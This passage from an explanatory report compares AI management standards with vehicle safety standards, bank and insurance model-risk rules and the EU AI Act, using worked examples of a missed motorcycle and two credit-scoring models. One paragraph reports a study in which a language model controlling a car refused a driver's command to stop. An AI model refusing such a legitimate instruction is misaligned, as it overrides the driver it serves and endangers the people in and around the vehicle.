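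This figure is much closer to the hardware target, but it depends entirely on three made-up fractions. The first is especially easy to get wrong because misses in different frames are not independent. A motorcycle that disappears against the sun in one frame will probably disappear in the next one too. Assuming independence would put the chance of missing an object in ten given frames in a row at (1/10,000)¹⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too low.

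Even if the figure of 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ were correct, it would not count as a failure to meet the target, because the target applies to random hardware failures, such as a chip wearing out. Engineers can estimate the rate of those failures from data on similar parts. ISO 26262 has no equivalent number for software design mistakes, and a camera miss is closer to those because the same network will usually make the same mistake with the same image. An hourly average can also hide periods of higher risk. If all the dangerous misses happened in the 1% of hours with low sun, the rate in those hours would be 100 times the average.

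Under ISO 21448, the carmaker decides how much risk is acceptable for the whole vehicle and looks for the conditions that cause dangerous misses. Under ISO/PAS 8800, it can then set a limit for the camera network, such as a maximum rate of gaps longer than half a second in low sun, and collect test data for that limit. The carmaker has to support each of the three fractions in the calculation with evidence.

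If the carmaker relied only on test-driving the finished car, it would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous event to show with 95% confidence that such events occur less than once in 100 million hours. A thousand test cars driving day and night would take 34 years. Werling and colleagues warn against this approach, known as the "approval trap", and recommend measuring the parts of a well-designed system separately.

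They illustrate this with three sensors and a car that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. A cautious estimate gives them failure probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002, since a sensor with no misses so far could still fail. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about:

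(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) ÷ 1,002² = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, so measuring the sensors separately needs a hundredth of the data. This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assumed only for a first analysis. If heavy spray blinded two sensors in 1 of 10,000 encounters, the failure probability would be about ten times higher.

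### Is ISO/PAS 8800 enough?

Werling and colleagues built on ISO/PAS 8800 but found that it didn't solve their main problem, because it assumes that the carmaker has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into performance requirements for each component. ISO 21448 suggests doing this for Level 3 and above but is vague about how. In the motorcycle example, the standards would help the carmaker test a limit on long gaps but wouldn't give it a method for deriving that limit from an acceptable number of deaths.

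According to ISO's introduction, ISO/PAS 8800 covers only the AI elements, and the analysis of the vehicle belongs in other standards, including ISO/TS 5083, which was published later in 2025 than the BMW paper. This division is reasonable, but it helps the carmaker only if one of those other standards contains a workable method. BMW developed its own method and obtained approval for its system, so the gap need not prevent approval, at least for a company with BMW's resources.

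Language models raise a different problem because they can refuse a driver's command or respond too slowly. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examined an open-source program that uses a language model to turn a driver's spoken commands into control of the car. They gave 30 commands to each of four models. One model refused an instruction to stop. Some answers took less than a tenth of a second, but some of the models that do well at other tasks took many seconds, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres each second.

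Feakins and colleagues criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for having only a few short sections on value alignment, which is making AI behave as people intend and in line with human values. One of the standard's suggestions is to specify the desired values, which for a language model can mean writing instructions in plain language. They point out that this approach remains untested in safety-critical settings, and conclude that current solutions are incomplete for language models that control vehicles.

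The experiment shows, as intended, that these failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen in traffic. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond faster. Ordinary performance tests would reveal a model that won't stop the car, so a carmaker doesn't need a theory of human values to reject it. The criticism is more convincing for behaviour that the tests don't trigger, since a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model has little control over how its developer trained it.

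### Related documents and revisions

Several of these documents are changing at once:

| Document | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in vehicle electronics | 2018 edition current; draft third edition out for ballot |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without a fault | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in vehicles | Published in December 2024; ISO has marked it for revision |
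| ISO/TS 5083 | Design and validation of automated driving systems | Published in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Published in January 2024; successor in preparation |

The 12-week ballot on the new ISO 26262 opened on 14 October 2026. UL Solutions' *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), an article by a certification company, predicted that the third edition would appear in 2027, adapt the part on software to machine learning and add guidance on training data. The new edition will still leave the missed motorcycle largely to other standards. The scope of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5* (2026), the draft on hardware, excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system works when nothing has malfunctioned.

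ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole process of developing and validating an automated vehicle. Simkin (2023), in *AI and Functional Safety*, described its focus as Level 3 and Level 4, where the car can drive under defined conditions without a person as backup. An annex to ISO/TS 5083 applies the ideas in ISO/PAS 8800 to automated driving. Simkin expected ISO/TS 5083 by the end of 2023 and ISO/PAS 8800 by March 2024, but both were late.

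ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies across sectors and comes from SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. It covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional safeguards around equipment that AI controls, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it gives guidance rather than requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the examples part closed in April 2026.

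The vehicle committee used this horizontal work without letting it override car safety. It adapted the general framework of ISO/IEC TR 5469 to vehicles and took its AI definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42's vocabulary standard, except where they conflict with safety definitions. This rule avoids some of the confusion over terms that device makers face when combining ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO 14971. If ISO/IEC TS 22440 introduces requirements that ISO/PAS 8800 lacks, the vehicle committee could add them in the planned revision.

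### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds for the carmaker

A carmaker also uses AI in places that the vehicle standards don't reach. ISO/IEC 42001 lets it manage all of them through one system, if it chooses a wide enough scope:

| AI system | Vehicle standards | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network in the traffic-jam pilot | Hazard analysis, safety requirements and evidence | General risk process, with no required level of safety |
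| Roadside camera that sends warnings to cars | ISO/PAS 8800 covers its effect on the car, but not its development | Can cover its development and use |
| AI tool that labels training images | ISO/PAS 8800 covers confidence in tools but has no specific guidance for tools that use AI | Can cover the choice, use and supplier of the tool |
| Camera that checks whether the driver is awake | Failures that could cause injury | Also unfair effects on individuals and groups |
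| Hiring software | None | Covered |

The driver camera shows why the carmaker might want both kinds of standard. Suppose it wrongly warns drivers with narrow eyes that they are falling asleep. If the alarms cause no accidents, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 give the carmaker little reason to act, much as ISO 14971 gives little reason to act on the triage tool's unequal waiting times. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 should at least make the carmaker look for the problem.

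ISO/IEC 42001 adds less on suppliers of safety-related parts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), another part of the draft third edition, already covers how companies that develop a system together divide the work. The AI standard is more useful for suppliers of systems that don't affect driving, such as a customer-service chatbot. It can also help companies assign roles that cross departments, for example by making one manager responsible for telling the safety team when the data team changes its labelling tool.

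A general AI management standard can't replace the vehicle standards, because it would let a manager accept the risk that a car will fail to detect a motorcycle. Under ISO 26262, the carmaker still chooses the ratings for a hazard's severity, exposure and controllability, but the highest ratings (S3, E4 and C3) always give the strictest safety level, ASIL D, whatever the manager thinks of the cost.

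### How the AI Act reaches cars

In the EU, an approval authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the carmaker can sell it. Regulation (EU) 2018/858 sets out the approval system, and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 sets general safety requirements, including those for automated vehicles. Both are listed in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act doesn't apply directly to AI safety components in cars.

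Instead, the Act amended the two vehicle regulations. When the Commission uses certain powers under them to write detailed rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15). The carmaker will have to meet whatever the Commission writes into the vehicle rules, but it doesn't have to show an approval authority that the traffic-jam pilot complies with the Act itself.

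The phrase "take into account" gives the Commission wide discretion. It could decide, for example, that a data recorder required by vehicle law already serves the purpose of the Act's event logs. The amendments omit Article 17, on quality management, so the carmaker doesn't need EN 18286 for the pilot.

ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, lists vehicle safety components among the products that face high-risk obligations from August 2028. That is misleading for cars, because those obligations don't apply directly to products in Section B, even after that date. The Act's high-risk rules do apply directly to the carmaker's hiring software from December 2027.

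Vehicle rules already cover some of the same issues. UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, allows approval of automated lane-keeping systems, including traffic-jam pilots. The EU added Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 for fully automated vehicles two years before it adopted the AI Act.

UN Regulation No. 156 requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing software updates and to renew the certificate at least every three years. Before the carmaker sends a retrained camera network to cars, it must assess whether the update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the carmaker may need to extend the approval or obtain a new one. The carmaker must also protect the car if an update fails, for example by restoring the old version. These rules apply to all software, so they don't include a method for checking whether the new network has become worse at detecting motorcycles.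 ISO/PAS 8800 is more useful for that.

### The UN rules on automated driving

The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, voted in June 2026 for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, it covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. The parallel Global Technical Regulation is for a different group of countries, including the United States and China, and takes effect only through their national rules.

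Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of the notice. UN regulations can then become part of EU vehicle approval, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules, as the European Commission (2025) explains in a proposal on vehicle law.

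The new rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. The January draft required automated systems to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes general requirements in the draft technical regulation, such as not causing collisions, but no numerical performance limits. The carmaker must present a safety case, which resembles the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800 but covers the whole driving system. The carmaker must also show that its simulations are credible, monitor the cars in use and report safety problems to the authorities.

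The safety case is supported by a safety management system that covers development, production and use. UN News (2026) reports that this system must be subject to audit, and Sidley describes periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The system looks a lot like an ISO/IEC 42001 management system, and a carmaker could reuse its document control and some audit records. But the UN audit concerns the safety of automated driving, and a carmaker that wants approval for the traffic-jam pilot can't leave that feature out of scope, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001.

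Governments are already discussing changes to the audit. GlobalAutoRegs summarises papers from an October 2026 meeting in which the Commission proposed harmonising the audit rules and having countries recognise each other's certificates. The Commission also suggested a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and a clearer division of responsibility between manufacturers and the operators of automated vehicles. The United Kingdom found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no matching assessment provisions, which could leave an auditor unsure what to check. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

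The United States will probably take a separate approach. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations. The road safety agency, NHTSA, is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. China told the January meeting that its national rules would build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

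At the October meeting, Japan proposed identifying the problems with end-to-end driving before deciding whether to amend the rules. In end-to-end driving, one AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan's concerns include how hard it is to see why such a model made a decision and to find the cause of an accident. An end-to-end system also makes the calculation for the missed motorcycle much harder, because it may have no separate step that detects objects, and so no miss rate for the carmaker to measure.

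## How do the two fit together in banking and insurance?

Bank supervisors' rules on models look more like ISO/IEC 42001 than the medical and vehicle standards do. Both the supervisors' rules and ISO/IEC 42001 concern how an organisation manages its models, and neither sets a limit on errors, so a bank can follow both in one process without much trouble. Supervisors wrote their rules mainly to protect banks from bad decisions, while the EU AI Act protects the people those decisions affect. The EU's banking authority found no significant contradictions between the Act and banking law, but a lender choosing between two models can still find that one fits the banking rules better and the other fits the Act better.

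### How a bank manages model risk

Suppose a lender builds a credit-scoring model that estimates how likely each applicant is to default on a personal loan. In the United States, the main text on managing such a model is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued in April with two other bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

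The lender starts by entering the model in an inventory, which records enough about every model in use or development for the lender to understand its risks. It then decides how material the model is, based on its purpose and how much business depends on it. A model that decides every personal loan needs far more scrutiny than one that forecasts how many people will visit a branch. The lender also considers its models together. If the scoring model and the model that sets reserves for bad loans both assume low unemployment, both will fail in the same recession.

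Validation normally comes before a model's first use. Validators check whether the design and data make sense, compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did, and keep monitoring the model as customers and the economy change. The regulators accept that interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical when a model's theory is hard to assess, as it is for many machine-learning models.

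The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. An analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't delay the launch doesn't provide effective challenge. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits of the management system, but a company could pass one even if nobody independent had looked for faults in the scoring model.

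The same principles apply if the lender buys its model from a vendor. The vendor may refuse to share its code or training data, but the lender should still understand how the model was designed, what data was used to develop it and how well it performs, and should check the results on its own customers.

### The American guidance became narrower in 2026

The April guidance replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued in 2011. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which represents American retail banks, called SR 11-7 an effective foundation even for AI, but argued that clarifying it would reduce barriers to adoption.

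The new guidance is less strict than the guidance the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, while the 2011 guidance set no such threshold, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out. The regulators also say they won't criticise a bank for not complying with the new guidance, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

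The definition of model risk changed too. SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences from decisions based on wrong or misused models, but the new guidance refers to adverse *financial* consequences. Under the new guidance, rejecting a good applicant therefore matters mostly as lost business or a possible lawsuit. American lending law still forbids discrimination, but a validator who follows only the model guidance has less reason to look for it. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring, which had an appendix on compliance issues, and the new guidance has no section on the subject.

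The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves), because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving. It covers a conventional machine-learning score but not a language model that reads bank statements and drafts a lending recommendation. An article in American Banker (2026) criticized the exclusion for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. Under the guidance, a bank's general risk management should still determine the controls on these tools.

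Supervisors have since filled part of the gap. By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters story summarised in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency now calls AI "super intelligence", a term taken from a recent executive order. The term doesn't imply that a bank's software outperforms people.

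The OCC's framework has sixteen components, including data governance, human oversight, testing and vendor risk, and covers credit decisions. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying AI by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write memos. This is sensible and close to how a company would rank systems under ISO/IEC 42001. But the framework creates no requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, so a bank can only infer from it what examiners will ask.

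State supervisors oversee about 79% of American banks, most of which are far below the $30 billion mark. In September, the supervisors' umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI examinations (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A small bank's state examiner may therefore ask more specific questions about AI than the federal guidance contains.

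### The British rule covers AI as one more kind of model

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, relies on SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). It took effect in May 2024 and contains five principles: identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. The principles apply to models a bank buys as well as those it builds.

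The British and American texts describe similar work but differ in reach:

| Point | US guidance of April 2026 | UK SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks, building societies and large investment firms with approval to use their own models for capital requirements |
| Force | No criticism for non-compliance alone | Supervisory expectation, with a senior manager responsible for the framework |
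| Models covered | Complex quantitative methods | All models that inform business decisions, whatever the technology |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | No exclusion |

Britain's SS1/23 covers a broader range of technology but still leaves out many lenders. A finance company without a banking licence could use the same scoring model as a large bank and have no SS1/23 duties.

The PRA (2025) discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025 to find out whether frameworks built under SS1/23 were sufficient for the new risks. In a separate series of roundtables, banks and insurers supported the existing approach, according to a summary by the Bank of England (2026). Breeden and Woods, two of the Bank's deputy governors, told the Chancellor that most participants saw no need yet for detailed AI-specific rules, although risk management would have to evolve as firms deploy more complex AI. Firms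 have an interest in avoiding new rules, so their support is better evidence that SS1/23 is workable than that it is sufficient.

Under the PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026), firms with approved internal models now also assess their stress-test models against SS1/23. How firms treat customers is mainly a matter for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from firms that tested AI under FCA supervision.

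### What Article 17(4) gives banks and what it leaves out

In the EU, an AI system that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk under the AI Act. Systems that detect fraud or score companies for business loans are not. The Act's recitals also exclude models that calculate a bank's capital requirements. That exclusion is hard to apply because EU capital rules expect a bank to use the same ratings in its lending decisions. The same model can therefore be high-risk when used for lending but not when used to calculate capital.

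Under Article 17(4), a bank that builds its own scoring model meets ten of the thirteen elements of the Act's quality management system by complying with the governance rules in EU financial law. Three remain:

- the risk management system for the AI;
- monitoring after the system goes into use;
- procedures for reporting serious incidents.

The three exceptions make sense because they all involve finding out whether the system harms people outside the bank. Bank governance rules already require clear responsibilities, controlled procedures and records, but they deal mostly with risks to the bank itself.

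The concession covers only the quality system. Even if the lender follows its governance rules, it still has to meet the Act's requirements for the scoring model itself, including those on data, logs, human oversight and accuracy. Article 17(4) also requires harmonised standards to be "taken into account", so EN 18286 is still a useful reference for a bank, but the bank doesn't need to build a second quality system around it.

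A software company that sells credit scores to banks gets no such relief unless it is itself a financial institution with governance duties under EU law. It needs the full quality system, so EN 18286 is more useful to it. The bank that buys the score is a deployer. Following its governance rules counts as meeting its duty to monitor the system, but it still has to make sure competent people oversee the system.

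Financial supervisors normally enforce the AI Act for AI that banks use in direct connection with financial services. A member state can choose another authority if it ensures coordination. A bank's hiring software has no such connection, so the authority responsible for employment AI supervises it. The European Central Bank supervises the financial soundness of the euro area's largest banks but doesn't enforce the AI Act. National authorities must report any findings that could matter to the central bank's work. A single scoring model could easily have two supervisors looking for different errors.

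### What the European Banking Authority compared

In a letter dated 21 November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, gave two Commission departments the results of its comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law. Regulation Tomorrow (2025) reports that an annex maps the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to obligations in those laws, including where the Act makes no special allowance for banks.

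Vixio's *No Structural Conflict Between EU’s AI Act And Existing Regulation, EBA Concludes* reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA) found "no significant contradictions" between the AI Act and the sector's laws, and called the Act complementary to them. Vixio says the laws compared include the revised payment services directive and DORA, the EU law on digital resilience in finance. It also lists life and health insurance pricing among the systems covered, but the EBA's letter names only credit scoring, so insurers shouldn't rely on the EBA's finding.

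The exercise is useful because the Act treats its various duties differently. Some count as met through bank rules, some can be combined with existing bank procedures, and others have no substitute. For a bank that builds and uses its own credit score, the Act's text gives roughly this picture:

| AI Act duty | Allowance for banks | What existing bank practice lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Quality system | Ten of thirteen elements count as met | The three exceptions |
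| Risk management | Can be combined with bank procedures | Risks to applicants' fundamental rights |
| Data and bias | None | A search for biases that could lead to discrimination |
| Technical documentation and logs | Can be kept with the bank's other records | The specific contents and automatic logs |
| Human oversight in the design | None | Proof that staff can understand and override the score |
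| Monitoring after release | Can be combined with bank monitoring | Continued compliance with the Act |
| Serious incidents | Fewer reports if equivalent reporting rules apply | Reports of breaches of fundamental rights |
| Conformity assessment and registration | None | Both; the bank does the assessment itself |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | None | An assessment of who could be harmed and how |

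Good model validation would supply much of the evidence for these duties. The validation file should already contain the test data, performance records and list of known weaknesses. The bank would mainly have to add results for different groups of applicants and show that loan officers can recognise a bad score.

### Two credit models

An illustrative case shows how the rules can favour different models. A lender in the EU receives 10,000 applications a year, 8,000 from the majority population and 2,000 from an ethnic minority. In each group, 5% of applicants would default. The lender has two models:

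| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer | 80% | 77% |
| Defaulters approved | 250 of 500 | 280 of 500 |
| Good majority applicants rejected | 608 of 7,600 (8%) | 760 of 7,600 (10%) |
| Good minority applicants rejected | 342 of 1,900 (18%) | 228 of 1,900 (12%) |
| Gap between the groups | 10 points | 2 points |

If each repaid loan earns €600 and each default costs €6,000, the yearly profits are:

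Model A: 8,550 × €600 − 250 × €6,000 = €3.63 million

Model B: 8,512 × €600 − 280 × €6,000 = €3.43 million

Model A does better in prudential validation, which assesses the bank's soundness, because it ranks defaulters better and earns about €200,000 more. But model B's 6% lower profit doesn't endanger the bank, so a supervisor would have little reason to object to it.

A careful validator would also be suspicious of model A. If the model rejects half of the applicants in each group who would default, 87% of rejected minority applicants would have repaid, compared with 75% of rejected majority applicants. This suggests that the model overestimates the risk of lending to the minority, which is a modelling fault as well as a fairness problem.

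The EU's new consumer credit directive favours model A, because it requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the borrower's interest and model A keeps 30 more people out of loans they can't repay. EU equality law favours model B. Under that law, a neutral-looking practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The lender would struggle to argue that model A is necessary, because model B is a workable alternative with a much smaller gap.

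The AI Act's data rules don't set a maximum gap, so they don't strictly require model B. But the lender has the same duty as the triage tool's maker to look for discriminatory biases and address them, so model A as it stands would be hard to defend. Perhaps many minority applicants arrived in the country recently and have short credit histories. Adding records of rent payments might then narrow the gap without approving more applicants who would default, which would be better than either model.

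Model B rejects 114 fewer good minority applicants but 152 more good majority applicants, so it rejects 38 more good applicants in total. None of the three sets of rules specifies how to weigh the gains for one group against the losses for the other.

### Measuring the gap

A real lender can't directly observe some of the numbers in the table. It finds out whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Ordinary outcomes analysis therefore reveals bad loans much more reliably than unfair rejections.

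The lender could buy data on how rejected applicants handled loans from other companies, or approve a random sample of those it would normally reject. If it approved 100 of model A's 1,200 rejected applicants at random, about 79 would repay and 21 would default:

79 × €600 − 21 × €6,000 = −€78,600

So the experiment would be expensive, even though most of these people would repay. It would also have to be limited to borderline cases, because the consumer credit directive allows lending only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay.

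Measuring the gap also requires data on ethnicity or a reasonable substitute. The AI Act's exception for correcting bias lets the lender process such data, but the consumer credit directive forbids using it to assess a borrower. The lender can comply with both by keeping the data in a separate test environment that the scoring model and loan officers can't access.

The case would be harder if the two groups had different default rates. Unless the model predicted perfectly, a given score could not correspond to the same probability of default in both groups while the groups also had the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Prudential validators care a lot about the probability a score represents, because the bank uses the score to set prices and reserves. A lender that adjusts its scores to equalize the error rates could understate the risk in one group.

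### How the lender could document its choice

Suppose the lender adopts model B for a year while it collects rent data. The validation report should record that model A ranked defaulters better, what the difference was worth, and whether any validator disagreed with the decision. The AI Act's technical documentation must describe trade-offs made to meet the Act's requirements, so the same explanation can be used there. The impact assessment should mention the majority applicants who lose out as well as the minority applicants who benefit.

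The lender also needs to decide in advance which results would make it reconsider its choice. It could review model B if the gap rises above 4 points or if defaults exceed 3.6% of approved loans, compared with an expected 3.2%. Without limits like these, the business side could switch back to model A after one bad quarter, or the lender could keep model B after the gap had returned.

If it chose model A instead, it would have to explain why model B wasn't good enough. Saving €200,000 a year would probably be a weak reason on its own. Evidence that model B failed badly in recessions would be much stronger.

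The consumer credit directive gives people assessed by automated processing the right to an explanation and to human intervention. The file doesn't replace that explanation, because a rejected applicant needs to know which facts lowered their score, and a chart comparing groups doesn't show this.

### Does "no contradiction" mean integration?

The EBA's finding is good evidence that a bank can comply with both sets of rules, but weak evidence about how much work this takes, since a legal comparison doesn't measure the time spent on records, tests and approvals. Four days after the EBA's letter, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in finance. Bird & Bird's *Recent developments on the interplay between AI and financial institutions* observes that both the letter and the resolution emphasise proportionate implementation without unnecessary burden. This emphasis suggests that compatible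 laws can still be burdensome to combine.

Handling incidents is one example of the extra work. If a software fault makes the scoring model wrongly reject minority applicants, it could breach the bank's own performance limits, count as a serious incident under the AI Act and require a separate report under DORA. Three departments could then investigate the same fault using different definitions and deadlines. These duties don't conflict, but the bank would have to make sure the departments' accounts agree.

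Changing the model could be a bigger problem. If the bank also uses model A to calculate its capital requirements, replacing it may be a material change that needs a supervisor's permission. The AI Act would push the bank to correct the bias, while the capital rules could make it wait. The bank could review the affected applications by hand while it waits, or use model B only for lending. But keeping two models would weaken the link between lending and capital that the capital rules are meant to maintain.

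As with medical devices, much of the work would remain even if a single law contained all the rules. Better coordination could remove duplicate reports and speed up approvals, but someone would still have to choose between models A and B.

### Insurance

The AI Act classifies AI systems used for risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. This does not cover systems that price car or home insurance or handle claims. Insurers get the same relief under Article 17(4) as banks, because EU insurance law already regulates their governance.

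In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issued an opinion to national supervisors on AI governance and risk management. The opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk, and it creates no new duties for insurers.

EIOPA expects an insurer to assess the impact of each AI system, then choose measures in proportion to that impact. Its opinion covers fairness, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and security. These are close to the Act's headings, so an insurer could use one set of procedures for both its health and car insurance models and apply them less strictly to the car insurance models. The insurer remains responsible for systems it buys from others.

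Suppose a car insurer's model identifies customers who rarely compare prices and raises their premiums. A validator who looks only at profit may approve the model because it improves the insurer's finances. The Act gives these customers little protection because its high-risk rules don't apply to car insurance, but insurance law requires firms to treat customers fairly and act in their best interests. In its opinion, EIOPA tells supervisors to consider those duties when they look at AI.

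A gap between groups also needs a different interpretation in insurance. Insurers routinely set prices by real differences in claims, which may be why older drivers pay more. EU law still forbids some accurate distinctions, such as charging men and women different premiums. A model that predicts claims perfectly could therefore be illegal, and one that leaves out sex could still price by it indirectly, through occupation or type of car.

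### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth to a supervisor

A certificate should let a supervisor skip a few basic questions about policies, roles and internal audits. But it is weak evidence that a credit score predicts defaults or treats applicants fairly, just as it is weak evidence that a triage tool catches urgent cases.

Neither SS1/23 nor the American guidance makes certification a substitute for validation. The EU concession for banks depends on compliance with financial law. The standards to take into account are harmonised ones, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard. A bank whose scoring model is already in a well-run validation programme gains little from a certificate for that model.

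The certificate is more useful for AI that the model rules don't cover well. An American bank could use ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its controls on the language model that drafts lending recommendations, since the model guidance excludes it and the OCC's framework is only for examiners. A lender too small to fall under the federal guidance could also use the standard to build an inventory and assign responsibilities. In both cases, the supervisor should care more about the controls than about the certificate.

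A bank that buys a credit score from a certified vendor must still test it on its own applicants. The vendor may have excellent procedures but a model trained in another country, where a short credit history means something different.

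## Who decides when the standards disagree?

In the EU, legislators first decide whether the AI Act applies to a product directly or mainly through the sector's own law. For medical devices, that decision is still in dispute. Standards committees try to prevent conflicts, but ISO and IEC have no general rule for whether horizontal or sector standards take precedence. Many decisions therefore fall to the notified body or regulator that examines a particular product, and courts can overrule either.

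### The two lists in Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act sorts product laws into two lists. The Act applies alongside the eleven laws in Section A, which cover products such as toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to products under the nine laws in Section B, which cover cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and, since July 2026, machinery.

The lists originally separated laws by how they work. Section A laws set general requirements and leave much of the detail to harmonised standards. Under Section B laws, an authority usually approved the product against detailed technical rules. Machinery law also relies on general requirements and harmonised standards but is now in Section B, so a law's place depends partly on what legislators could agree on.

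Machinery moved through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, with which the European Union amended the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also set new dates. The Act's high-risk requirements now reach companies in four ways:

| Product | Place in the Act | How the requirements reach the maker | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage software | Annex I, Section A | Directly, together with device law | 2 August 2028 |
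| Factory robot | Annex I, Section B | Through AI requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Car | Annex I, Section B | Through vehicle rules that take the Act into account | No deadline |
| Hiring or credit software | Annex III, the list of sensitive uses | Directly | 2 December 2027 |

The original dates were August 2026 for the sensitive uses and August 2027 for products. Legislators postponed them mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

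Systems already on sale get more time. If the maker sells the first copy of its triage tool in July 2028, it can keep selling the same version without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to release early and update slowly, which could harm patients if the tool needs retraining. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

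### When sector rules can replace part of the Act

The new Article 2(13) also allows duplication to be reduced without moving a whole sector out of Section A. The Commission can limit particular AI Act duties if the sector's law already provides equivalent or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, and if the limit doesn't reduce the overall protection that the Act provides. The Commission must specify which systems and duties qualify, and on what conditions, by 2 August 2027.

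For the triage tool, accuracy is a fairly good candidate, because device law already requires evidence that the tool performs well. Event logging is a poor one, because device law has no general duty to keep logs. Risk management is harder to judge, because device law covers injuries but not unfair waiting times.

The Commission could plausibly let device law govern the risk of injury and leave the Act's risk management duty in place for discrimination. A company might argue that good protection of health is enough to replace the whole duty, because of the word "or" in "health, safety or fundamental rights", but the condition on overall protection makes this argument weak.

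Article 2(13) covers the requirements for the system itself and most of the provider's duties, including the quality system. It doesn't cover registration, monitoring after sale or incident reporting, which are in other parts of the Act. The Commission can therefore do little under Article 2(13) about duplicated monitoring plans, although it must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

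The final text requires the Commission to use delegated acts, although some reports on the political agreement said it would use implementing acts. The difference affects who can stop the Commission. A committee of national representatives oversees implementing acts, while either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act outright. They have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.

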